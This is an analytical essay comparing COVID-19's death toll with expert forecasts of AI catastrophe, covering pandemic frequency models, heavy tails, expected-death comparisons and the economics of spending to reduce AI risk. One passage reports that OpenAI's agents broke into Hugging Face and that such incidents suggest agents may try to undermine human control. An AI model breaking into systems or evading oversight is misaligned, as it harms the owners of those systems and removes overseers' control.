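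Vinay Prasad, a physician who criticised the response to COVID-19, doubts that even AI could make a virus that kills everyone. Evolution favours variants that spread more easily, and these may be less deadly, as Omicron was. This is a reasonable argument against extinction but a weak one against smaller disasters, since the coronavirus could evolve in the same way and still killed millions of people.

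The forecasts require very different numbers of deaths:

| Forecast | Deaths needed | Compared with COVID-19 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven harm, by 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) | 50, or $100 billion | 1/442,000 | 62% |
| Human-caused epidemic, in 2028 (2025 study) | 100,000 | 1/221 | 0.3%, or 1.5% with more capable AI |
| Dangerous AI capabilities, by 2030 (Saeri and colleagues) | 1 million, or $100 billion, or intangible harm | 1/22 | 21.5% |
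| Engineered disease, by 2030 (2022 experts) | About 80 million | 3.6 times | 1.22% |
| AI catastrophe, by 2030, with rapid progress (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) | About 800 million | 36 times | 1% |
| Extinction from AI, by 2100 (2022 experts) | Nearly everyone | Over 350 times | 3% |
| Loss of control within three years (Christiano) | None specified | None | 15% |

None of these surveys included a question about how likely AI is to cause a disaster as deadly as COVID-19. The closest thresholds were one million deaths, which experts could replace with financial or intangible harm, and 80 million deaths. Anyone who wants a probability for an AI disaster that kills 22 million people has to guess a figure between the estimates for those two thresholds.

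### Are the numbers fit for use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to serve as a guide. There is also no theory of AI comparable to the laws of physics that astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement. Good forecasters earn trust by being right about many ordinary events, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to think that this skill carries over to an event that is extremely rare or has never happened.

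Time will not sort the good forecasters from the bad ones very quickly either. Suppose someone cannot decide whether to believe Christiano's 15% or a sceptic's 0.1%, and gives each a 50% chance of being right. If three years pass without a loss of control, Christiano's chance of being right falls only to

(0.5 × 0.85) ÷ (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 46%

If there is a loss of control, it will settle the matter too late to be of any use.

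Christiano said in Toronto that there is no quantitative model or class of past events from which to derive a probability of AI catastrophe. He still gives a number because "high risk" could mean 2% or 60%, and listeners couldn't tell whether they agreed with him. This is a good reason to state a number, but it doesn't make the number more accurate.

A government also can't avoid the question by ignoring the numbers, since doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is small or nothing would help. Prasad says it is hard to know whether the chance of AI causing a nuclear or smallpox catastrophe is 10%, 1% or less than 0.00001%. Someone who gave these three figures equal weight would get an average of 3.7%, nearly all of it from the highest. To get below 0.1%, they would have to be about 98% sure of the lowest figure, which is much more certainty than Prasad expresses. Narayanan and Kapoor could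 fairly reply that the three figures are arbitrary, so their average is too. They prefer policies that make sense whatever the probability is.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two writers who have spent much of their careers on exaggerated environmental fears, makes a different complaint. They say that the focus on extinction draws attention away from likelier disasters, especially those that people cause by misusing AI. They discuss a 2025 study in which the research institute RAND ruled out extinction through nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads, even though hundreds of millions of people might die. Such a war could kill many times as many people as COVID-19 did and would still not count. This is a strong objection to extinction as the only measure, but it gives no reason to think that the risk of catastrophe is low. (The writers say that they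 have no special expertise in AI.)

### When the argument itself is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out another problem in a 2010 paper, *Probing the Improbable*. An argument may show that a disaster is extremely unlikely, but the argument could contain a mistake. The actual probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(argument sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

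A very low estimate of risk is only as trustworthy as the argument behind it. Suppose a careful analysis finds that an AI system has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a 1% chance that the analysis is flawed, and the risk in that case is one in 1,000, the overall risk is about one in 91,000. That is about 11 times the original estimate, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is flawed.

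The same formula reduces very high estimates. If an argument implies a 90% chance that AI will destroy humanity, but there is a 50% chance that the argument is flawed, the overall risk is lower than 90%. It would be 46% if the risk were 2% in the case where the argument is flawed. Arguments for near-certain doom usually depend on several claims about how capable AI will become, what goals it will have and whether people could stop it. Yampolskiy's 99.99% would require him to be almost sure of every claim. Estimates of a few per cent change less, because an error could move them in either direction.

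### Who answers the surveys

The people who answer a survey about AI risk may not be typical of those who received it. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* notes that researchers who think the subject is silly may not bother to reply. Suppose 1,000 researchers receive a survey, and 200 of them would put the risk at 20% while the other 800 would say 1%. The average for all 1,000 is 4.8%. If 40% of the worried researchers reply but only 10% of the others do, each group will send 80 replies, and the average of those replies will be 10.5%. The overall response rate would be 16%, close to that of the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Saeri and colleagues had replies from 20% of the experts for whom they could track a response rate.

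About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament said they had attended a meeting on effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The Institute's 2026 panel had a different group of experts. Even assuming rapid AI progress, they gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, slightly below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts had given without that assumption. AI had advanced enormously in the meantime, so the choice of experts may explain the difference better than the evidence does.

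People who work on AI safety also disagree about the risk. Astral Codex Ten describes a survey of them in which the median chance given for an AI-related catastrophe was about 10%, and individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

Some sceptics suspect that AI companies promote frightening forecasts because the forecasts make their products seem powerful. Prasad makes this point but thinks the people who issue the warnings believe them. Infobae cites the website Gizmodo, which observed that urgency helps safety organisations raise money but called it cynical to stop at that explanation. A forecaster's interests are a reason to examine the evidence more closely, but Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would apply equally to a forecaster with nothing to gain.

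### How earlier forecasts of AI turned out

Nobody can yet score the forecasts of catastrophe for 2100, but some of the tournament's other questions now have answers, including how well AI would do on several tests by certain dates. Superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of only 9.7%, and experts only 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki. One question was when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The median superforecaster expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025.

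The forecasters in the 2025 pandemic study made a similar mistake. Most of the experts thought language models would not match the team of virologists until after 2030, but tests indicated that an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025. So one condition for their higher estimate of 1.5% a year was met before the study came out.

This record weakens the argument that the superforecasters' low estimates deserve more trust because of their general skill. They were slower than the experts to see how fast AI would improve, and the 2026 panel thought faster progress would make catastrophe several times more likely. But the superforecasters did better than the biosecurity experts on the laboratory trial, in which AI helped novices less than those experts had predicted. Someone who always expects AI to advance quickly may predict its results in mathematics contests well and still be wrong about harms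 such as epidemics.

When the Institute checked the tournament's short-term questions, it found little connection between how accurate participants were and how worried they were about human extinction. Readers therefore can't use the results so far to choose between 0.38% and 3%.

Many of these forecasts may also be out of date. The Delphi experts gave their last answers in November 2025, and the Institute's 2026 survey closed on 10 June, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Christiano made his estimates after that attack and cites recent incidents as evidence that AI agents may try to undermine human control. Nobody has asked the Delphi experts again, so it is unknown whether they would now give higher figures.

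## Putting past deaths and future risks on one scale

COVID-19's death toll covers four past years, while forecasts of AI catastrophe cover anything from the next three years to the rest of the century. A fair comparison needs the same period, the same population and the same minimum number of deaths for both risks. It also needs to use future pandemics instead of COVID-19, because past deaths can't be prevented. Dividing each risk's expected deaths by the number of years then gives annual figures to compare, and repeating the calculation with other plausible inputs shows which ones change the answer.

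### The break-even probability

The simplest comparison ignores time. About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If an AI catastrophe would kill all of them, its expected deaths equal the pandemic's 22.1 million excess deaths at a probability of

22.1 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.27%

With the 7.0 million reported deaths, the break-even probability is 0.085%. A smaller disaster needs a higher one:

| Deaths in the AI disaster | Break-even with excess deaths | Break-even with reported deaths |
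|---|---|---|
| 8.2 billion (everyone) | 0.27% | 0.085% |
| 820 million | 2.7% | 0.85% |
| 82 million | 27% | 8.5% |
| 22.1 million | 100% | 32% |
| 1 million | None | None |

Even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, the less worried group, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, which is above the break-even probability of 0.27%. This does not show that AI is a greater risk than pandemics, because the forecast covers 78 years and the world will probably have other pandemics in that time. The break-even probability is still useful for a sense of scale. If AI has more than about a 1 in 370 chance of killing everyone, its expected death toll is higher than the number of deaths COVID-19 caused.

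### Deaths per year

Suppose that every year there is a 2% chance that a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 begins. This figure is only an illustration for now. The expected deaths are 2% of 22.1 million, or about 0.44 million a year. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone within 20 years:

0.01 × 8.2 billion ÷ 20 years = 4.1 million a year

That is about nine times the figure for the pandemic. But if the chance is 0.01%, the expected deaths fall to 41,000 a year, less than a tenth of the pandemic's. The two figures are equal when the chance of extinction over the 20 years is about 0.11%.

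Using reported deaths instead of excess deaths lowers the pandemic figure from 0.44 million to 0.14 million a year, a factor of about three. Raising the assumed AI risk from 0.01% to 1% increases the AI figure by a factor of 100, and published opinions about AI differ by more than that. Settling the long dispute over India's death toll would therefore barely reduce the uncertainty in the comparison.

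The tournament's forecasts give less arbitrary figures. Spread over 78 years, the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI comes to 0.4 million expected deaths a year, about the same as the illustrative estimate for another COVID-19. The experts' 3% comes to 3.2 million a year, seven times the COVID-19 estimate.

Dividing by the number of years spreads the risk evenly, which may be wrong if most of the danger falls in the few years when AI systems first become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. It is also accurate only for small probabilities. A risk of 5% a year comes to about 64% over 20 years instead of 100%, because a catastrophe that kills everyone can happen only once.

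### How often pandemics come

The illustrative 2% is in the middle of the published estimates, but researchers arrive at those estimates in very different ways.

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used the historical record. They collected 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 and stopped there because later vaccines and treatments ended many epidemics early. For the 182 epidemics with adequate records, they calculated the intensity:

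intensity = deaths ÷ (world population × duration in years)

They then fitted a curve showing what share of epidemics reach any given intensity, and combined it with the number of epidemics that began each year between 2000 and 2019. For example, if 2.6% of epidemics are as intense as COVID-19 and about three begin every decade, the yearly chance of such an epidemic is 0.026 × 0.3, or roughly 0.8%. That is close to their result of one every 129 years.

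Marani and colleagues originally estimated one such epidemic every 59 years, or 1.7% a year. *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), published in March 2023, cut the estimated risk by more than half, to one every 129 years. The curve for intensity is the same in both versions, so the error seems to have been in how often epidemics begin. The summary on the corrected paper's first page still puts the chance of living through a pandemic "similar to COVID-19" at 38%. The corrected text gives 17%, but for a pandemic eight times as intense, which is what Marani and colleagues think COVID-19 might have been without restrictions. For a pandemic of COVID-19's actual intensity, a rate of once in 129 years means a chance of about 54% over a 100-year life.

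They also measured COVID-19 by its reported deaths, about 2.5 million a year when they wrote. Excess deaths were more than twice that, and on the same curve, a pandemic that intense would occur only about once in 200 years.

Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, used simulations to estimate the risk of pandemics, as insurers do for earthquakes and floods. Their model starts an outbreak of influenza or a new coronavirus somewhere in the world, with randomly chosen values for how contagious and how deadly it is. It then simulates the spread of the disease from place to place, accounting for travel and for countermeasures such as vaccines. They simulated the next year 100,000 times. In about 2,900 of those simulations, a pandemic began that killed at least 22 million people, which gives a chance of 2.9% a year.

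Madhav and colleagues give a 2–3% annual chance of a pandemic with COVID-19's death toll, for which they cite 6.5 million reported deaths. In their results, however, a 2–3% chance corresponds to 22–35 million deaths, and a pandemic with more than 8 million deaths has a 4.5% chance. Their model includes all direct deaths, reported or not, so the best match is IHME's 18.0 million. The results imply a chance of a little over 3% for that toll.

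Most of the team worked at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, which keeps the model's code private, so outsiders cannot fully check it. The published intervals also measure only the simulation's randomness. If the model overestimates how easily diseases spread between continents, running it another 100,000 times would not reveal the error.

In *What Comes After COVID*, published in the magazine Asterisk, a forecaster takes a simpler approach, using the record of past pandemics to estimate a 16% chance that a new pathogen will kill more than 20 million people between 2023 and 2032. The forecaster lowers this to 13% to account for better hygiene, then to 10% for faster detection and vaccine development, before considering other factors. The next table converts the 16% to a yearly chance and assumes that each such pandemic kills 22.1 million people.

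| Estimate | Event | Yearly chance | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marani and colleagues, corrected | As many reported deaths per year as COVID-19 | 0.8% | 170,000 |
| Marani and colleagues, original | Same | 1.7% | 370,000 |
| Asterisk, starting figure | More than 20 million deaths | 1.7% | 380,000 |
| Madhav and colleagues | At least 22 million direct deaths | 2.9% | 630,000 |

The highest estimate is almost four times the lowest. That gap matters more than the difference between the WHO and IHME death tolls but far less than the disagreement about AI.

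### Pandemics worse than COVID-19

Each row of that table has a flaw in common with the illustrative 2%. The probability is for a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19, but the calculation treats every such pandemic as exactly that deadly. Some would be much worse. An exceedance curve includes them, because it gives the chance of an event at every size. These are points on the curve from Madhav and colleagues:

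| Chance in a year | Deaths at least |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,400 |
| 5% | 5.6 million |
| 2.9% | 22 million |
| 1% | 68 million |
| 0.5% | 110 million |
| 0.1% | 220 million |

Respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year across the 100,000 simulated years, nearly six times the 0.44 million from the simple calculation. Only 1.4% of the simulated epidemics kill more than 50 million people, but they cause 68% of the deaths. If the yardstick is 2.5 million deaths a year, the chance that AI kills everyone within 20 years would have to be 0.61%, rather than 0.11%, to match it.

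Including the worst pandemics therefore favors AI's defenders, and leaving them out is an easy mistake. Someone who uses COVID-19 to represent all future pandemics but extinction to represent all AI disasters is comparing a fairly ordinary pandemic with the worst AI disaster.

Nobody has produced an equally detailed curve for AI, but the few available points suggest that its shape may be different. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters thought AI was about twice as likely as natural disease to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the experts' estimates made it about 14 times as likely. Pandemics, however, have a long record of killing tens of millions of people, while AI has no such record. Someone could believe both that the next disaster as deadly as COVID-19 will very probably be a natural disease and that a disaster 40 times as deadly would more probably come from AI.

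### Heavy tails

In the simulated years, most of the deaths come from a few enormous events. A made-up outbreak shows how this can happen. It starts with one death, and each month there is an 80% chance that it ends. Otherwise, the total number of deaths grows tenfold. The chance of at least 10 deaths is then 1 in 5, of at least 100 is 1 in 25, and of at least 1,000 is 1 in 125. Each step up is ten times as deadly and one-fifth as likely, so it adds twice as many expected deaths as the step before. If nothing limited the outbreak, the expected deaths would be infinite, even though four outbreaks in five would kill only one person.

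Statisticians call this a power law. The chance of exceeding *x* deaths is proportional to

1 ÷ *x*^α

where a smaller α means a heavier tail. In the example α is 0.70. Marani and colleagues found 0.71 for the intensity of real epidemics. Whenever α is 1 or less, the average is infinite unless something caps the losses.

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, found such a tail in 2,500 years of data, starting with the plague of Athens. Their statistical method keeps the average death toll finite by accounting for the size of the world's population. They conclude that nobody should compare deaths in pandemics with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders. Falls from ladders may kill somewhat more people in a bad year than in a normal one, but never 1,000 times more. Someone who looked only at recent decades would therefore learn a lot about the risk of such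 falls but might learn almost nothing about the risk of pandemics.

In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb adds that with a tail this heavy, people should not base decisions about risk on an expected average. This complicates any comparison of expected deaths, because the average depends mostly on events too rare to appear in the data.

The evidence for the power law is weaker than Cirillo and Taleb suggest. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) reanalyses their 72 epidemics and finds that the data could follow a power law, but that distributions with thinner tails fit equally well. This is unsurprising with only 72 data points, few of them very large. The choice of distribution greatly affects the estimated probability of the worst cases. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* extrapolates a power law fitted to epidemic deaths since 1500 to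 the death of everyone, where there is no data. Its author chose that distribution largely for simplicity and accepts that the real tail could be flatter or steeper.

### From a forecast to a yearly risk of dying

Another way to put forecasts on one scale is to convert each one into an added annual chance of death for the average person. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, did this with the tournament's forecasts of engineered pandemics to assess whether faster scientific progress is worth the risk of making biological weapons easier to build.

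The experts gave a 1.22% chance that an engineered disease would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2030, and an 8% chance by 2050. To find the yearly risk between those dates, one first works out the chance of getting through the 20 years, given that nothing has happened by 2030:

(1 − 0.08) ÷ (1 − 0.0122) ≈ 0.931

A risk of 0.35% a year for 20 years gives the same result, since 0.9965²⁰ is also about 0.93. Clancy's figure is 0.35% a year for the experts and 0.06% for the superforecasters. The experts' yearly risk is lower before 2030 (0.18%) and after 2050 (0.05%). Clancy warns that these changes over time are weak evidence, because the forecasts behind them vary so much from person to person.

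He then converts the forecasts into a yearly risk of death of 0.002% for the superforecasters and 0.04% for the experts. In a population of 8.2 billion, that is about 160,000 and 3.3 million expected deaths a year, respectively. A 0.35% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills exactly 1% of humanity would account for only 0.0035 percentage points of the experts' 0.04%, so most of their figure must come from pandemics that kill a far larger share.

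If the superforecasters are right, engineered pandemics would kill fewer people on average than another COVID-19 would if it had a 2% chance of happening each year. The experts' view implies that engineered pandemics would kill more people than all the respiratory pandemics that Madhav and colleagues simulated. Clancy covers only biological dangers, not AI systems that escape human control, so neither number is an estimate of the total risk from AI. But the numbers aren't wholly independent of AI, because he thinks language models could help people without the necessary skills make a biological weapon.

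### Pandemics that AI helps cause

A pandemic that someone starts with AI's help belongs under both pandemic risk and AI risk, so an analyst who includes it in both totals counts the same deaths twice. The analyst also has to decide how many of the deaths to attribute to AI, because some attackers would have succeeded without it.

Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study estimated a 0.3% yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic, or 1.5% with more capable AI. If such an epidemic killed 2 million people on average, the expected deaths would be 6,000 a year without the more capable AI and 30,000 with it. The additional 24,000 would be counted as AI risk and the other 6,000 as pandemic risk.

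Whether to count the 24,000 as pandemic deaths or AI deaths depends on the purpose of the comparison. A health ministry planning vaccine production needs to count them as pandemic deaths, since the patients will need the same vaccines whoever made the virus. A parliament debating rules for AI companies needs to count them as AI deaths. Either choice is acceptable as long as the analyst subtracts them from the other total.

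Madhav and colleagues exclude bioterrorism and laboratory accidents from their estimate of 2.5 million deaths a year, so an analyst can add human-caused pandemics to it without counting any twice. But some of the experts who gave 3% for extinction from AI may have been thinking of an AI that designs a plague, so adding their estimate for engineered diseases could count the same event twice.

AI might also prevent pandemic deaths, for instance by speeding up vaccine design. A complete account would subtract the lives saved from AI's estimated death toll, but forecasters have mostly estimated the harm.

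### Other yardsticks

Catastrophes other than COVID-19 would serve equally well as a yardstick, and they give different impressions of the same risk. Comparisons with COVID-19 can obscure this by making the pandemic seem like a natural unit of disaster.

The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 20 and 100 million people. Marani and colleagues use 32 million, which would make the break-even probability for extinction 0.39%. But the world had fewer than 2 billion people then. The same share of today's population would be about 140 million people, which would make the break-even probability 1.7%. An analyst who compares disasters from different centuries has to choose between the number of deaths and the share of the population killed, though for COVID-19 the two measures give nearly the same result.

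Estimates of how often a pandemic as severe as the 1918 flu happens vary even more than those for COVID-19. The corrected figure from Marani and colleagues is once in 879 years, or 0.11% a year. In *Pandemic risk*, the economists Victoria Fan, Dean Jamison and Lawrence Summers cite an estimate of 0.5% to 1.0% a year from a model made for the insurance industry. Jamison later worked with Madhav on the simulations. Fan wrote in a foreword to the 2023 paper that its estimates of pandemic losses were much larger than those she had published with Jamison and Summers.

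HIV has killed about 44 million people since the epidemic began, twice as many as COVID-19, according to UNAIDS, the United Nations agency for the disease. Those deaths occurred over more than 40 years, with about 630,000 in 2024. WHO estimates that tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, which is as many deaths as countries officially attributed to COVID-19 in four years.

| Yardstick | Expected deaths a year | Chance of extinction from AI within 20 years that would match it |
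|---|---|---|
| COVID-sized pandemic, at 2% a year | 440,000 | 0.11% |
| HIV, at the rate of 2024 | 630,000 | 0.15% |
| Influenza as in 1918, at 0.5–1.0% a year | 0.7–1.4 million | 0.17–0.34% |
| All respiratory pandemics in the simulations | 2.5 million | 0.61% |
| Tobacco | 7 million | 1.7% |

Someone who believes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone within 20 years can truthfully say that it threatens nine times as many lives a year as another COVID-19, or that it threatens fewer than tobacco does. Writers will tend to choose between these comparisons according to whether they want AI to look dangerous or manageable.

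The tobacco comparison also shows how much expected deaths leave out. Tobacco kills a similar number of people every year, most of them fairly old, and many of them chose to smoke. Under the assumption about AI, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everyone does. Few people would consider these problems nearly the same, even though their average death tolls differ by less than a factor of two.

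### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Another weakness of expected deaths is that a large enough disaster can outweigh everything else, however improbable it is. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that at least 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth if humanity survives. Cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would therefore save 100 million lives on average. By this measure, a reduction far too small for anyone to detect is worth more than four times as much as preventing the entire COVID-19 pandemic.

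The economist Martin Weitzman described a related problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). If people have limited data about a danger, they cannot rule out very extreme outcomes, and as the outcomes get worse, their probability may shrink more slowly than the harm grows. Weitzman showed that, under some standard assumptions about how people value consumption, the expected loss is then infinite, a result known as the dismal theorem. It implies that society should give up almost everything to reduce the danger slightly. Weitzman took this as a warning about cost-benefit analysis, not as advice.

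William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in 2011 that the theorem holds only if losing all consumption is infinitely bad. A society that believed this would pay almost any price to avoid even the smallest chance of an asteroid strike, and no society does.

A disaster cannot kill more people than are alive, which makes the average number of deaths finite but not reliable. In the made-up outbreak above, the expected deaths are about 1,840 if the outbreak can kill at most 10 billion people, and about 920 if it can kill at most 1 billion. Lowering the limit halves the average, although only one outbreak in 10 million would reach 10 billion deaths.

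Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of an enormously good or bad outcome can outweigh the certainty of a lesser one. The view is hard to reject, even though it sounds absurd. An official might have to choose between saving a million people for certain and taking a 99% chance of saving 10 million. Most people would prefer the second option. The official could then be offered more steps like this, each multiplying the number of lives by ten and the probability by 0.99. If each step is an improvement, then so are 1,000 of them together, which leave the official with a chance of about one in 23,000 of saving an unimaginable number of people. To refuse that gamble, the official must reject a particular step or accept that a series of improvements can make things worse. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe this dilemma in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities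 and Enormous Values* (2024), and Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse.

Others prefer to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day. But people can divide a risk into parts small enough to fall below any threshold. A 1% chance of extinction over 20 years is about one in 730,000 per day, so a government that applied Buffon's threshold to each day's risk would ignore it for all 20 years.

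How much this objection matters for AI depends on how likely someone thinks an AI catastrophe is. If the chance is 1%, ordinary reasoning is enough to justify precautions, since people routinely insure their homes against less likely events. The objection has force against anyone who thinks the chance is one in a billion but still wants AI to take priority because so many future lives are at stake.

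### Whether extinction is worse than its deaths

If harm is measured by deaths alone, the loss of 8.2 billion people is only 371 times as bad as COVID-19. Derek Parfit argued against this view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and civilization might last for a very long time.

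One reply is that an act is wrong only if it harms somebody, and people who are never born cannot be harmed. On that view, the second war is worse mainly because an additional 1% of people die. One difficulty with this view is that it seems to imply we would do nothing wrong by leaving a poisoned world to future people, provided that our choices also determine who those people are.

Clancy's results suggest that people who disagree moderately about the risk of death may reach very different conclusions about what to do. When he counts only deaths and leaves out the end of civilization, the benefits of faster science exceed the costs, even with the experts' forecasts. When he includes extinction, the costs exceed the benefits in one version of his model if the experts are right and the future is worth more than 100 years of humanity's present welfare. With the superforecasters' numbers, the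 future would have to be worth vastly more for that to be true. The yearly extinction risk he derives for the experts is 140 times the one for the superforecasters, while their yearly risks of death differ by a factor of only 20.

### Deciding without a single average

If nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe to within a factor of 100, one option is to choose a policy that does reasonably well across the whole range. Suppose that respiratory pandemics kill 2.5 million people a year on average, and that the chance of extinction from AI within 20 years is either 0.01% or 1%. A government can afford only one of three programmes. The first prevents 10% of pandemic deaths, the second prevents 10% of expected AI deaths, and the third prevents 6% of both.

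| Programme | Deaths prevented a year if the AI risk is 0.01% | Deaths prevented a year if it is 1% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics only | 250,000 | 250,000 | 160,000 |
| AI only | 4,000 | 410,000 | 246,000 |
| Both | 152,000 | 396,000 | 98,000 |

A programme's regret is the number of additional deaths that the best programme would have prevented. The minimax regret rule selects the programme whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the one that works on both problems. The government has to decide which probabilities are worth considering, but not how likely each one is. The choice of which to consider can matter just as much. If the government adds a 10% chance of extinction to the list, the rule selects the programme for AI alone.

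Another option is to report the whole distribution instead of the average. In the simulations of Madhav and colleagues, the respiratory pandemics that begin in a given year kill fewer than 1,400 people in 90% of years and at least 68 million in 1% of years. Almost no year has a death toll near the average of 2.5 million. A health minister can use the distribution to decide how severe a pandemic hospitals should be ready for. For AI, the same group of forecasters would need to estimate the probabilities of disasters that kill a thousand, a million, 20 million and a billion people by the same date. Readers could then compare the two risks at the death toll that concerns them most.

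## From the size of a risk to the money it deserves

The COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States about 4% of a year's economic output (GDP), and the disease killed roughly 0.3% of people. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) suggests that giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce AI risk might be worthwhile, because many experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe in the next decade at 0.3% or more. Jones admits that the analogy has many limitations, and he derives his estimates from a model that doesn't depend on it.

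The model starts from the value of a statistical life, about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. GDP per person is about $85,000, so Americans should in principle be willing to give up more than a year's output, or 5 to 6% of GDP a year for 20 years, to eliminate such a risk. But nobody knows how to eliminate the risk from AI, so the right budget also depends on how much spending can reduce it.

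### A rule for spending

In the model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and safety. They should keep adding to safety until the last dollar does only as much good there as it would have done if they had consumed it. A dollar spent on safety does good by making extinction slightly less likely, and the benefit is that reduction multiplied by the value of the rest of the person's life. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, this condition becomes

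*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

The left side is the spending share divided by the consumption share. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it is at least 0.01, in which case 1% more spending would lower a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. He measures the value of life in years of consumption. An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so $10 million is about 180 years' worth. With a 1% risk, the right side is

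0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Jones concludes that it could be right to spend at least 1.8% of GDP. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

The full model allows for diminishing returns:

risk = (1 − *φ*) × *δ* + *φ* × *δ* × e^(−*αx*)

Here *δ* is the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* is the share of it that money can remove, *x* is spending, and *α* measures how quickly spending works. In the baseline case the risk is 1%, money can remove at most half of it, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that half, which leaves 0.75%. The danger comes after ten years. These are some of the results:

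| Assumption | Best share of GDP, every year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Half the risk (0.5%) | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Twice the risk (2%) | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
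| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random values, such as a risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%.

Those zeros occur when even the first dollar does less good than it costs. Jones's approximate test multiplies the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years of spending, and the value of removing all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. Any result above 1 justifies some spending, and the baseline case gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. The result falls to 0.3 if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, and to 0.6 if the risk stays at 1% but money is only a fifth as effective. A zero can mean that AI is nearly safe or that people can do little about the danger. The 33.1% figure depends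 on the ranges Jones chose, so it is not the probability that safety spending is useless. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, zeros fell to 12.8% of the runs and the average share rose to 20.7%.

The main claims have changed little since the March 2025 working paper. Jones presented the same results in conference slides that August. The published version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), is a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026). Its abstract keeps the benchmark of 4% and 0.3% and the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, but it now refers to risks over "the next decade or two" instead of the next decade. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) converts the 1% to more than $310 billion a year and again reports an average of about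 8%, with zeros in about a third of the runs.

### What 15.8% of GDP would buy

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with a value of $10 million per life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 158% of a year's GDP, or about $134,000 per American. This lowers the risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, which at that value is worth about $33,000, or about a quarter of the cost. Jones values removing all the removable risk at only 60% of a year's GDP.

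The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The working paper measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year blocks, so ten years of forgone consumption count as one. With consistent units, the first dollar in the baseline case buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero.

There is still a case for spending after this correction, but it depends much more on the size of the risk. By the same arithmetic, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. At 5%, the lower of the two medians from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the best amount to spend is about 8% of GDP a year. The shortcut formula needs the same correction, which reduces its result from 1.8% of GDP to 0.18% a year over a decade, or about $56 billion a year. The formula still gives a positive amount at a 1% risk because it assumes an effectiveness of 0.01,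 while such small sums achieve less than that in the full model.

### Testing the COVID-19 benchmark

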